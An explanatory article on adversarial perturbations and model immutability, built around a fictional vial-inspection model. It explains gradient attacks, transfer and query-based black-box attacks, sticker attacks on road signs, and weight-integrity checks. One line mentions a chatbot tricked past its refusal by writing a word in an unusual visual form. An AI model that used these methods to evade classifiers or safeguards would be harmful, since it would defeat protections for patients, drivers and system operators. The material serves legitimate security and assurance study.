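# Adversarial perturbation and model immutability in AI risk frameworks

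## What are adversarial perturbation and model immutability?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an AI model's input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output or one that an attacker has picked. Model immutability means that a deployed model does not change itself and that nobody can change it without authorisation and detection. Security researchers study perturbation, and immutability is more a concern of software and quality managers. Both affect how long a test of a model remains good evidence about it.

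Imagine a pharmaceutical company that fills glass vials with medicine. A camera photographs each vial on the line, and a model takes the photograph and returns one of two answers, accept or reject. (The company is fictitious, and so are all its numbers.)

### The model as a function

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it:

$$f_\theta(x) = y$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, and $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a neural network, most of the parameters are weights, which set how strongly one part of the network influences another. On the vial line, $x$ is a greyscale photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, represented as a list of one million brightness values between 0 and 1.

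A classifier is a model that outputs one label from a fixed set. *An Overview of Laser Injection against Embedded Neural Network Models* (2021) describes how a neural network classifier computes a raw score for each label, then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. If a vial scores 2.0 for accept and 0.5 for reject, softmax gives probabilities of 82% and 18%.

Training is the process that sets $\theta$. Engineers feed the network photographs that people have already labelled, and a loss function turns each answer into a number that is large when the answer is bad. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. If the vial just mentioned is sound, its loss is 0.20; if it is cracked, 1.70. The gradient is the list of slopes showing, for every weight, how the loss would move if that weight rose slightly.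 Training pushes each weight in the direction that lowers the loss and repeats this over many photographs. (One can also hold the weights still and take the gradient with respect to the pixels, which is where many attacks begin.)

Inference is using the finished function on new inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the period of training the training stage and the period of inference the deployment stage.

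### Small changes to the input

An input with an adversarial perturbation is called an adversarial example. The usual illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, is a photograph of a panda that a network labels correctly until someone alters it slightly. The mistake is surprising because the original and altered pictures can look identical to a person.

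*SDM* (2026) gives the usual formal definition. Write $f_k$ for the score of label $k$, $x$ for the original input with correct label $y$, and $x'$ for the altered one. Then $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_{k} f_k(x') \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_p \le \epsilon .$$

The left side means that the highest-scoring label is wrong, and the right side means that $x'$ is at most $\epsilon$ from $x$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change that a test allows the attacker, and the subscript $p$ indicates the distance measure.

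The size of a perturbation depends on how distance is measured, so a budget means little unless the distance is stated. Under the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the size is the largest change to any single pixel. The vial camera records 256 brightness levels, so a budget of 2/255 lets an attacker shift every pixel by up to two levels, which an inspector would be unlikely to notice. Under the $\ell_2$ distance, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting all one million pixels by two levels has an $\ell_2$ size of about 7.8. Turning ten pixels from black to white makes a speck that a sharp-eyed inspector could find, but its $\ell_2$ size is only 3.2. Under $\ell_\infty$, the speck is the larger change, with a size of 1, the maximum possible, compared with 2/255 for the shift.

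What counts as "small" also varies. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (2019) lists as typical an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 8/255, almost ten times smaller, for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) concedes that distances of this kind are a poor measure of what people perceive as similar, and that slight geometric changes can also fool a classifier. Turning a vial by two degrees changes many pixels along its edges by far more than 2/255, though anyone would call it the same vial. Researchers still use these distances because they are easy to compute and compare.

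A budget is one part of a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change.

Attacks can be classified by the attacker's goal. An attack is targeted if the attacker needs one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The distinction disappears when there are only two labels, because only one wrong label is possible. If a model can only accept or reject vials, every error on a cracked vial is an accept.

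Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or develops the attack on a substitute model in the hope that it will also work on the target. Vassilev and colleagues add a grey-box range in between, which includes an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. They explain that white-box attacks, although they assume a lot of knowledge, are useful for testing a system against the worst attacker it could face.

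What an attacker can change depends on their access to the system. A glass supplier who wants cracked stock to pass inspection can put a faint pattern on the glass but can't control the lighting or the camera angle. An employee who can reach the image file between the camera and the computer can set every pixel exactly. Testing the vial model against one of these attackers is weak evidence of how it would perform against the other, even if the test report lists the same $\epsilon$ for both.

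### What it can mean for a model to stay fixed

People use the word "immutable" loosely about models. The software vendor hoop.dev's blog post *Immutable Lightweight AI Models for CPU-Only Deployment* conflates locked weights, no silent edits, no drift, and the same output for the same input everywhere. A model can have some of these properties without the others.

Immutability can mean that the model does not learn in use. *Annex 22*, a draft guideline on AI in medicines manufacturing from PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, defines a static or frozen model as one whose parameters are all final and which no longer adapts to new data. The vial model would fail this definition if it learned from the operators' corrections every night. By March, the company would be using parameters $\theta$ that nobody had tested in January, even though nobody had decided to change them.

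However, freezing $\theta$ does not make outputs repeatable. A frozen language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question in different ways, and PIC/S treats deterministic output (identical outputs for identical inputs) as a separate condition. Freezing also does not prevent drift, a change over time in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that makes a model less accurate. For example, if the lamp above the line yellows, accuracy can fall even though the weights have not changed.

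Immutability can also mean that nobody can alter the model undetected. *AI Integrity* (2026) defines model weight integrity as the weights staying free of unauthorised or secret modification during training and inference. The main threat it describes is an attacker who swaps the legitimate weights for poisoned ones. Its remedies include periodically checking the served model against a reference hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if the file changes. Google (2025) proposes digitally signing the model during training and checking the signature before each use. *Atlas* (2025), a design for tracking where models come from, requires tampering to be detectable, not impossible, and most talk of immutability in this sense should probably be read the same way. This sense is also independent of whether the model keeps learning, since an intruder can replace a frozen model,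 and a model that learns nightly may be well protected against intruders.

The broadest meaning covers the whole served configuration, which is everything that determines the output in use, including weights, preprocessing, instructions, decoding settings, software and hardware. The vial in the earlier example had an 82% probability of accept. If the line accepts only above 90%, it discards the vial. If a technician lowers the threshold to 80%, the vial goes to a patient, although the hash of the weights file is unchanged.

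For models that customers reach over a network, the customer may not even learn of such a change. DigitalOcean, a cloud company, lists weights, inference software, hardware, routing and guardrails as parts that can each change behind one unchanged service name. Version pinning, which binds an application to one identified model version until its operator chooses to move, removes some of this uncertainty. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) shows how much can remain. It describes language-model agents for credit decisions in which software may rewrite the agent's instructions and tool-calling logic but never the model's weights, and a hash identifies the served model. The record-keeping worked: all 540 tamper-evident logs from the experiments, 43,814 records in total, passed verification. But the paper is careful to say that logs do not make behaviour reproducible. A hosted model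 can behave differently under identical instructions if the provider changes it, if decoding settings shift, or if a tool or document search returns different data. (The last of these is arguably a change of input and not of configuration. For language models the line between the two is partly a matter of bookkeeping.)

Immutability can also apply to records about a model rather than the model itself. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) calls for "immutable provenance", meaning protected logs of data flows, decisions and human interventions. Such logs help investigators, but they don't prevent the model from changing or guarantee that their entries are true. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), which stores a fraud detector's outputs on a blockchain, acknowledges that an attacker who controls the server could falsify a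 prediction before it is permanently stored. Similarly, the vial line could keep an unaltered ledger that lists vial 4,117 as "accepted, model version 3.2" even though version 3.3 accepted it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "computational integrity" for the missing guarantee that an output came from running the stated program on the stated input.

### Why the two risks belong together

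Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system meets its requirements in its intended use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), written for the US Department of Defense, adds that this confidence holds only while the system operates within its defined scope, and that it has to last through the system's life. The paper defines risk as the severity of a mishap combined with its probability. On the vial line, wrongly rejecting a vial costs a little money, but wrongly accepting one may injure a patient, so wrong acceptances can be the larger risk even if they are much rarer.

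A risk framework is a published method by which an organisation finds its risks, judges them, decides what to do about them and records who accepted the risks that remain. Some guidance is looser, such as *Principles for the security of machine learning* from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC offers the principles as context for decisions and states that they are not a checklist, but it also holds that designers who do not understand these weaknesses cannot assure anyone that a system is safe.

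Much of the evidence behind assurance comes from tests because, as Kapusta and colleagues note, there is typically no formal theory to guarantee how a complex model behaves. They also note that nobody can test every condition. The vial camera's photographs have one million pixels with 256 levels each, so the number of possible photographs has about 2.4 million digits, and the company tests 10,000 of them.

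Suppose the model gets 9,960 right. The 99.6% accuracy applies to one function $f_{\theta_0}$ and one range of inputs $X_0$, the kind of photograph in the test set. To rely on it next month, the company has to assume that the model on the line is still $\theta_0$, with the rest of the served configuration unchanged, and that the photographs still come from $X_0$. The test cannot establish either assumption because both concern what happens after it.

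A change in either $x$ or $\theta$ can therefore invalidate the evidence. Kapusta and colleagues warn that performance is likely to change after deployment, either because the AI is updated or learns or because the scenarios change. Attackers can also change the inputs or the parameters. In their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues call the ability to perturb inputs at deployment "testing data control" and the ability to alter parameters "model control". A backdoor uses both, since the attacker first plants a hidden response in the model, often through its training data, and later triggers it with a pattern in the input. A company that checked only its photographs or only its weights would miss part of this attack.

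There is a tighter connection, and it is visible in the notation. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* writes the set of adversarial examples around an input $x_0$ with correct label $y_0$ as

$$\mathcal{A}_\epsilon(x_0, y_0; \theta),$$

with $\theta$ inside the brackets. Change the weights and the set changes. So the company cannot measure resistance to perturbation once and carry the figure over to the next version. Suppose version 3.2 has a robust accuracy of 90%, meaning that it still classifies 90% of test inputs correctly under a stated attack and budget. Version 3.3, retrained on newer photographs, might score 99.7% on ordinary vials and 60% under the same attack. A company that repeated only the ordinary test would record an improvement. The same goes for a robustness certificate, a proof (or statistical guarantee) that no change within the budget alters the output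 for a given input: it covers the function that somebody analysed and no other.

Keeping $\theta$ fixed preserves the model's weaknesses along with its test evidence. If the glass supplier finds a pattern that turns reject into accept, the pattern can keep working until somebody changes the system, and it can work on every other line that runs the same copy under similar conditions. Retraining on photographs of the pattern may fix that weakness, but it produces a new $\theta$, for which the 10,000-vial test is no longer direct evidence. Kapusta and colleagues see the same difficulty in systems that learn, where adaptation can improve performance but requires the operator to monitor, retest and control configurations for as long as the system runs.

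In its draft annex, PIC/S says that critical manufacturing applications should not use models that learn in use. A static model may change only under change control, in which people record each change, assess it and, where needed, test the model again. PIC/S may still revise these rules. The European Medicines Agency consulted on the draft in 2025 and reports that the responses suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI, which the draft excludes from critical uses. The agency scheduled an expert workshop on the guidance for 30 June and 1 July 2026.

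## How can a small change to an input change a model's output?

The effect is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant to get a score, and decides by the score's sign. Suppose a classifier takes 1,000 numbers as input, every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and a positive score means accept. One input gets a score of +2.

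### Many small pushes in the same direction

An attacker now moves every input by 0.03, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003, which is trivial. But there are 1,000 of them and they all lower the score, so it falls by 3, to −1, and accept becomes reject. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put the argument in general form. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\eta$ the perturbation, then

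$$w \cdot (x + \eta) = w \cdot x + w \cdot \eta, \qquad \text{and } \eta = -\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w) \text{ gives } w \cdot \eta = -\epsilon m n,$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the average size of a weight. A budget of 0.03 was more than the attacker needed. At 0.02 the score reaches zero, and anything above that flips the decision.

Suppose instead a coin toss decides the direction of each move. The moves are as large as before, but most of them cancel out. The standard deviation of the total is $\sqrt{1000} \times 0.003$, or about 0.1, so changing the classification would take a shift of about 21 standard deviations. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, puts the chance of that below one in $10^{96}$. A tester who tried a million random patterns would probably never see the score move by more than 0.5, and could truthfully report that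 the classifier withstands random noise of 0.03.

The gap widens with the number of inputs, since the deliberate shift grows with $n$ and the random one only with $\sqrt{n}$. The ratio between them is about 32 for 1,000 inputs and 1,000 for the million-pixel photographs on the vial line. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, give the geometric reason: in a space with many dimensions, a direction picked at random is almost always nearly perpendicular to the one that does the damage. They conclude that it is not enough to stress-test a system with random perturbations. (The growth with $n$ does depend on the average weight staying about the same size as inputs are added. If $m$ shrank in proportion to $1/n$, the product $\epsilon m n$ would not grow at all.)

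In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) altered handwritten digits by about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the network under attack got every one wrong. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times larger, made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% still got the correct label. Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked a linear model that told 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on digits altered by 0.25 per pixel, which people can still read easily.

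### Gradient attacks

A neural network is not linear, but over a short enough distance any smooth function nearly is. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $\nabla_x L$ its gradient with respect to the pixels. The gradient now does the job that the weights did in the linear example. It is also cheap to compute, because an attacker with the parameters can use the same procedure that engineers use in training.

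The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, is the linear attack carried over to this approximation:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

To attack the vial model, an attacker takes a photograph of a cracked vial, computes the loss for the correct label (reject), and finds the slope of that loss for each of the million pixels. The attacker keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.25$, this single step made a maxout network, a type of neural network built from linear pieces, misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On a large photograph, a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference in brightness that an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an image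 classifier, assigned.

Depth can increase the effect, since each layer may stretch the change it receives from the one before. Bastounis and colleagues bound the total stretch by taking the most that each layer's weights can stretch a change and the steepest slope of each function between layers, then multiplying all of these together. If ten layers could each double a change, the bound would be a factor of 1,024. The actual stretch may be much smaller than the bound.

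Keeping only the signs of the gradient makes sense under $\ell_\infty$ because it limits each pixel's change separately, so the attacker may as well change every pixel by the full amount. An $\ell_2$ limit applies to all the pixels together, so the attacker should change pixels more where the slope is steeper. Suppose an image has two pixels with slopes of 4 and 3, and the limit is 1. The best $\ell_\infty$ attack moves both pixels by 1 and raises the loss by about 7. The best $\ell_2$ attack moves them by 0.8 and 0.6, in proportion to the gradient, and raises the loss by about 5. Under an $\ell_1$ limit, which caps the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker would change only the steeper pixel and raise the loss by about 4.

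A single step relies on a gradient that is accurate only near the starting point. Projected gradient descent takes many shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big).$$

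Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget, and $\Pi$ is a projection that maps any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50 with a budget of 0.03 and steps of 0.01. Three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection puts it back at 0.53. If the gradient at that pixel later changes sign because other pixels have changed, the pixel's value can move back down, a reversal that the one-step method doesn't allow.

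Projected gradient descent may stop at a point where no small move raises the loss, even though a point with higher loss exists elsewhere, so people usually repeat it from several random starting points inside the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points for each of several test images. The end points were far apart but had nearly the same loss, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured from this that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. They acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist. A failed attack is therefore good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would fail too, but much weaker evidence that no adversarial example exists.

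These formulas all describe untargeted attacks, which increase the loss for the correct label. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the wanted label $t$ and reverses the sign to decrease the loss for $t$. The difficulty depends on the target. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried every wrong label for each handwritten digit. They report that the version of their attack they judged best needed an average $\ell_2$ distortion of 1.9 for the easiest wrong label and 6.0 for the hardest. Test results for targeted attacks are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the testers chose the targets.

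### Looking for the smallest change that works

One can also drop the fixed budget and look for the nearest adversarial example. This was the original formulation, from Szegedy and colleagues:

$$\min_{r}\ \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = t, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^n.$$

The problem is to find the smallest change $r$ that produces label $t$ and still leaves a valid image. The linear example has an exact solution. The smallest $\ell_2$ change that brings the score to zero is the score divided by the $\ell_2$ size of the weights, $2/3.16$, or about 0.63. The problem is hard for a neural network because the condition $f(x+r) = t$ is either true or false, which doesn't show how to adjust $r$ to meet it. Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. They minimised $c\lVert r \rVert_2$ plus the loss for label $t$, and searched for a value of $c$ that gave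 a small change and label $t$.

Carlini and Wagner improved the penalty. They minimise

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p + c \cdot g(x+\delta), \qquad g(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\ -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z_i$ is the raw score for label $i$. Suppose that a cracked vial scores 2.0 for reject and 0.5 for accept, and that the attacker wants accept. With $\kappa = 0$, $g$ is 1.5, and it falls to zero when the two scores are level. After that the penalty has nothing more to gain, and the optimiser can spend its effort on making the change smaller. A positive $\kappa$ makes it continue until accept leads by that margin. The constant $c$ sets how much a wrong label matters relative to size. If it is too small, the attack stays near the original image and fails; if it is too large, the attack succeeds with a needlessly large change. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest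 $c$ that works.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties and found that the quality of the adversarial examples differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. The worst was the usual training loss, which earlier papers had mostly recommended. They also had to round each pixel to one of the 256 levels that an image file can hold, and their changes were sometimes so small that rounding could undo them. In an extreme case, they fooled a network called Inception v3 by changing only the last binary digit of each pixel.

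Carlini and Wagner also wrote a version of their attack for $\ell_0$, which counts the changed pixels and ignores how much each one changes. A count has no useful gradient, so they run the $\ell_2$ attack, find pixels that contribute little, fix those at their original values, and repeat until the attack fails. The $\ell_0$ version suits an attacker who can change a few pixels but not the whole image.

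### Attacks without the weights

Everything so far needs $\nabla_x L$, and an outsider can't compute that directly. There are two common ways round this.

An attacker can train a substitute model and use adversarial examples built against it, because these examples often transfer between models, even ones with different architectures or training data. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer among six digit classifiers and found that between 2% and 87% of the examples built for one model fooled another. Examples built for a network with 200 units in each hidden layer fooled one with 100 units 20% of the time, but only 7% worked in the other direction. Goodfellow and colleagues had much more success against the averaged output of twelve networks trained from different random starting points. Perturbations designed against just one of the twelve gave the whole group an error rate of 87.9%.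 The size of the perturbations probably explains part of the difference. Szegedy and colleagues used about the smallest changes that would fool the source model, which left no margin for differences between models, while Goodfellow and colleagues used a full budget of 0.25.

An attacker can use $\kappa$ to help adversarial examples transfer between models. Carlini and Wagner used large-margin examples built on an undefended network to attack a defended one. Vassilev and colleagues cite research that attributes transfer to the target's vulnerability and the complexity of the substitute model used to build the examples. They also describe universal perturbations, which are single patterns that cause errors when added to most images and can transfer between architectures.

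The other way is to query the target itself. Suppose the linear classifier sits behind a website that returns its score. The attacker submits the original input and gets 2.000. They then raise one of its values by 0.01 and get either 2.001 or 1.999, which reveals the sign of that value's weight. After 1,001 queries they have every sign and can apply the same 0.03 pattern as someone who stole the weights. In a neural network the signs can change from image to image, so the same method estimates the gradient only near the image being attacked.

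One query per pixel would be slow for a photograph of a million pixels, and much of the research on query attacks is about reducing the number of queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically succeed with under 1,000. Hiding the scores makes the attack harder but not impossible. An attacker who sees only labels can start from an image that already gets the wrong label and move it gradually towards the original, rejecting any step that restores the correct one. The final image looks like the original but lies just on the wrong side of the boundary.

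### "Small" for text, tables and software

Pixel distances are convenient because brightness is continuous and every pixel has the same scale. Other data lack one or both of these properties. Carlini and Wagner say that each domain needs its own distance measure and limit their claims to images.

Text is made of discrete units, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in tiny steps. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "sound" to "cracked", for example. The number of edits is also a poor measure of how much a text has changed. Adding "not" to an inspection note reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can replace every word and preserve it. A tester wants a change that would leave a competent reader's answer the same, but no simple formula captures that condition.

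The same applies to language models, but instead of a wrong label, the attacker often wants a response that the developer trained the model to withhold. The model may treat two requests differently even though they mean the same thing to a person. Vassilev and colleagues mention a chatbot that refused a request in plain English but complied when one word appeared in an unusual visual form. They put the semantic distance between the two versions at zero, even though many characters differed.

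In a table, each column has its own unit, and some columns depend on others. Consider a loan application with an income of £40,000, debts of £10,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of 0.25. An $\ell_2$ distance on the raw numbers would count a £1 change in income the same as a change of 1.0 in the ratio. Rescaling the columns helps, but an attack that lowers only the ratio still produces an application whose ratio doesn't match its income and debts. A more useful budget might limit what an applicant could plausibly misstate, or what a false statement would cost them.

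Software files are harder to alter than images because a modified malicious program must still run and do its damage, or there's no point in evading the detector. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks designed for images often fail here because they produce impossible files or network traffic. Many detectors also work on a summary of the file, such as a list of the functions it calls, so an attacker who knows what summary would evade detection must still write a working program that matches it. However, the change doesn't have to be hard to notice. Adding a million bytes that the program never uses would be an enormous perturbation by any pixel-like measure, but it may have no drawback for the attacker.

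### Why are models vulnerable?

Researchers disagree about the cause. Szegedy and colleagues thought of adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets", scattered among ordinary inputs and hard to find by random sampling. Goodfellow and colleagues replied that networks fail because they are too linear. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because these are easy to train, but in such networks many small changes to an input can add up to a large change in the output. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved images along the gradient-sign direction, they found long unbroken stretches of wrong answers, where the pocket theory predicts isolated points. In 2016, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* called the linear explanation "generally accepted".

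Later measurements complicate the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Carlini and Wagner checked the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the target label's score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the two images usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the gradient-sign direction crosses more of these regions than a random direction does. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. That is true if the assumption is that the network is exactly linear between the two images, but both measurements can hold if the path crosses many regions with nearly the same slope. Mądry and colleagues also found some adversarial examples in directions where the loss should fall, judging by the gradient at the original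 image. Local linearity explains why attacks that need little computation work, but it doesn't account for every adversarial example.

It also doesn't explain why the harmful direction is there to begin with. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, locate the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

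$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\,f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Some features meet the first condition but not the second. For example, most cracked vials might come from one furnace, which leaves a faint texture in the glass that changes the brightness by one level. The texture predicts cracks, so the model will learn to use it. An attacker who can change the brightness by up to two levels can erase the texture and replace it with its opposite. Inspectors wouldn't notice, because they don't look at the texture.

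"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" describes an experiment in which a photograph of a dog is perturbed slightly until an ordinary network outputs "cat", and is then labelled "cat". The same is done, with various labels, for a whole training set. To a person, the new labels look wrong. Yet a new network trained on this set achieves good accuracy on normal photographs with correct labels. Only the perturbations could have taught it about cats, so they must contain patterns that real cats also have. This would also explain transfer, since two models trained on similar data will tend to pick up the same fragile patterns.

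The experiment shows that fragile features exist and that networks use them, but, as Ilyas and colleagues say in a footnote, it doesn't show that these features cause every adversarial example. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) adds that many fragile features may be less strange than they look, because they are entangled with features that people recognise. A faint glint along the edge of a crack would be entangled in this way, but the furnace texture would not, because it has nothing to do with the crack itself.

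Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, separate attacks on fragile features from what they call adversarial bugs, which are blind spots in one particular set of weights. To tell them apart, they train four more copies of the network from different random starting points. If a perturbation changes the copies' output as well, it has probably altered a feature of the data. If only the attacked network changes its answer, it is probably a bug. They also made a batch of adversarial examples designed not to transfer, then applied the random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes that they had used in training. About 86% went back to the correct label, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time. Very small perturbations often exploited bugs and larger ones mostly exploited features. (Crawford and colleagues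 think that the two lie on a continuum, and that their method may fail for networks whose training runs differ a lot.)

Whether a weakness is a bug or comes from fragile features matters to anyone deciding whether to replace a model. Retraining on the same data from a new random start would probably remove many of the old bugs and introduce others, so a list of known bad inputs would go out of date. Weaknesses that come from fragile features would mostly remain, because the new model would learn the same features. Removing those features from the data is also hard. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain mainly robust features, and ordinary training on it produced a more robust network. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the network's robust accuracy was 2.0% for perturbations of up to 8/255, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples.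 They found that fragile features remained in the supposedly robust set.

### What the inevitability theorems prove

A third line of explanation looks to geometry. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate it with points scattered evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, where the class is "north" if the first coordinate $x_1$ is positive and "south" if it is negative. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so the average of $x_1^2$ is $1/n$. Markov's inequality then gives

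$$P\big(|x_1| \ge n^{-1/4}\big) \le n^{-1/2}.$$

In a million dimensions, at least 99.9% of the points lie within 0.032 of the equator, while two points picked at random are typically about 1.4 apart. So almost every point is a short step from the other class. Better training would not help, because the classifier in this example is already perfect.

A point that crosses the equator does change class, however, so the new answer is correct, while an altered photograph of a panda still shows a panda. People still recognise the panda, which suggests that real image classes are better separated than the two hemispheres. How well any theorem about image classifiers applies in practice depends on how closely its assumed data resemble real images.

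Bastounis and colleagues compare twelve rigorous results of this general type. Their assumptions differ widely, as a selection shows.

| Classifier | Data | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any | With enough inputs, a small change to each can shift the output a lot |
| Any | Classes that are not too concentrated in the input space | Most points have an adversarial example that is close relative to the dimension |
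| Any that errs on a small constant share of points | Two concentric spheres | The average distance to an error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Neural network of a given architecture | A distribution constructed for the proof | Some perfectly accurate networks are fragile and others are robust |
| Neural network of a given depth and layer sizes | A well-separated distribution constructed for the proof | Every accurate network of that size is fragile, but some larger network is accurate and robust |

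None of these results shows that every accurate model of every kind of data must be fragile, and the last two prove that robust networks exist in the cases they cover, though finding one by training may still be very hard. Attackers face a similar problem, because five of the twelve results prove that a perturbation exists without giving an algorithm for finding it. Some results also hold only in the limit of very many dimensions, so they are of little use in judging whether the distance is worryingly small for a camera with a million pixels.

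In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a presentation for NIST, Vassilev (2025) says that impossibility results have made security "intractable". If he means theorems like these, he is claiming more than they prove. Bastounis and colleagues say more cautiously that theory offers a plausible high-level explanation of the failures seen in practice, and they acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practical computation. They do argue that regulators who demand reliability in general, unquantified terms must take the theorems into account. That seems fair, since resisting all small changes may be impossible for some tasks, whereas a requirement with a stated budget and threat model can at least be tested.

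The theorem about networks of a given architecture also implies that a robustness figure may not carry over to a new version of a model. The theorem's fragile and robust networks are all perfectly accurate on ordinary data, and their parameters can be arbitrarily close, so even an update that barely changes the weights requires a new robustness test.

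## How far do these attacks work against systems in use?

Most of the attacks described so far alter an image file directly. An attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign can usually alter only the sign, and the camera's distance and angle to the sign and the light on it change as the car approaches.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed a pattern that could be put on a road sign and still fool an image classifier as viewing conditions changed. Cameras may not register very faint alterations, printers can't reproduce every colour, and the attacker can't control what is behind the sign. So they searched for a single pattern that worked on average over many photographs of the sign, taken from different distances and angles, with further variations in cropping and brightness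 added by computer. They penalised colours that would print badly and confined the pattern to patches resembling graffiti. The attack relies on drivers ignoring the stickers because they are used to defaced signs. Since the stickers are plainly visible, a pixel budget such as 8/255 would be no use for describing the attack.

In the lab, black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier label it "speed limit 45" at all 15 combinations of distance and angle tested, from 5 to 40 feet away. Stickers imitating graffiti lettering worked at 10 of the 15. When the researchers then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, the first set of stickers produced the same wrong label in 84.8% of sampled frames.

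These figures are limited evidence about systems in use. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifier themselves and used its weights to design the stickers. They also cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With partly random cropping, the classifier assigned the attacker's chosen label to 70% of the pictures, though it still got 90% of them wrong overall.

A car's camera images aren't already cropped to the sign, so the car needs a detector, a model that finds the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported the finding in its title, but Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their attack to a detector called YOLO. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial recognition system, in real driving conditions.

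### Testing four commercial cars

One success on one car doesn't show how common the weakness is. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They chose three published sticker attacks that had already transferred between research models in the physical world, including the detector version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. None had public code, so they rebuilt the attacks and checked that the copies worked about as well as the originals, or better. The cars' software was closed, so they computed the stickers on two public detectors and hoped the stickers would also work on the cars. Every attack was meant to hide a sign so that the car would not display it to the driver.

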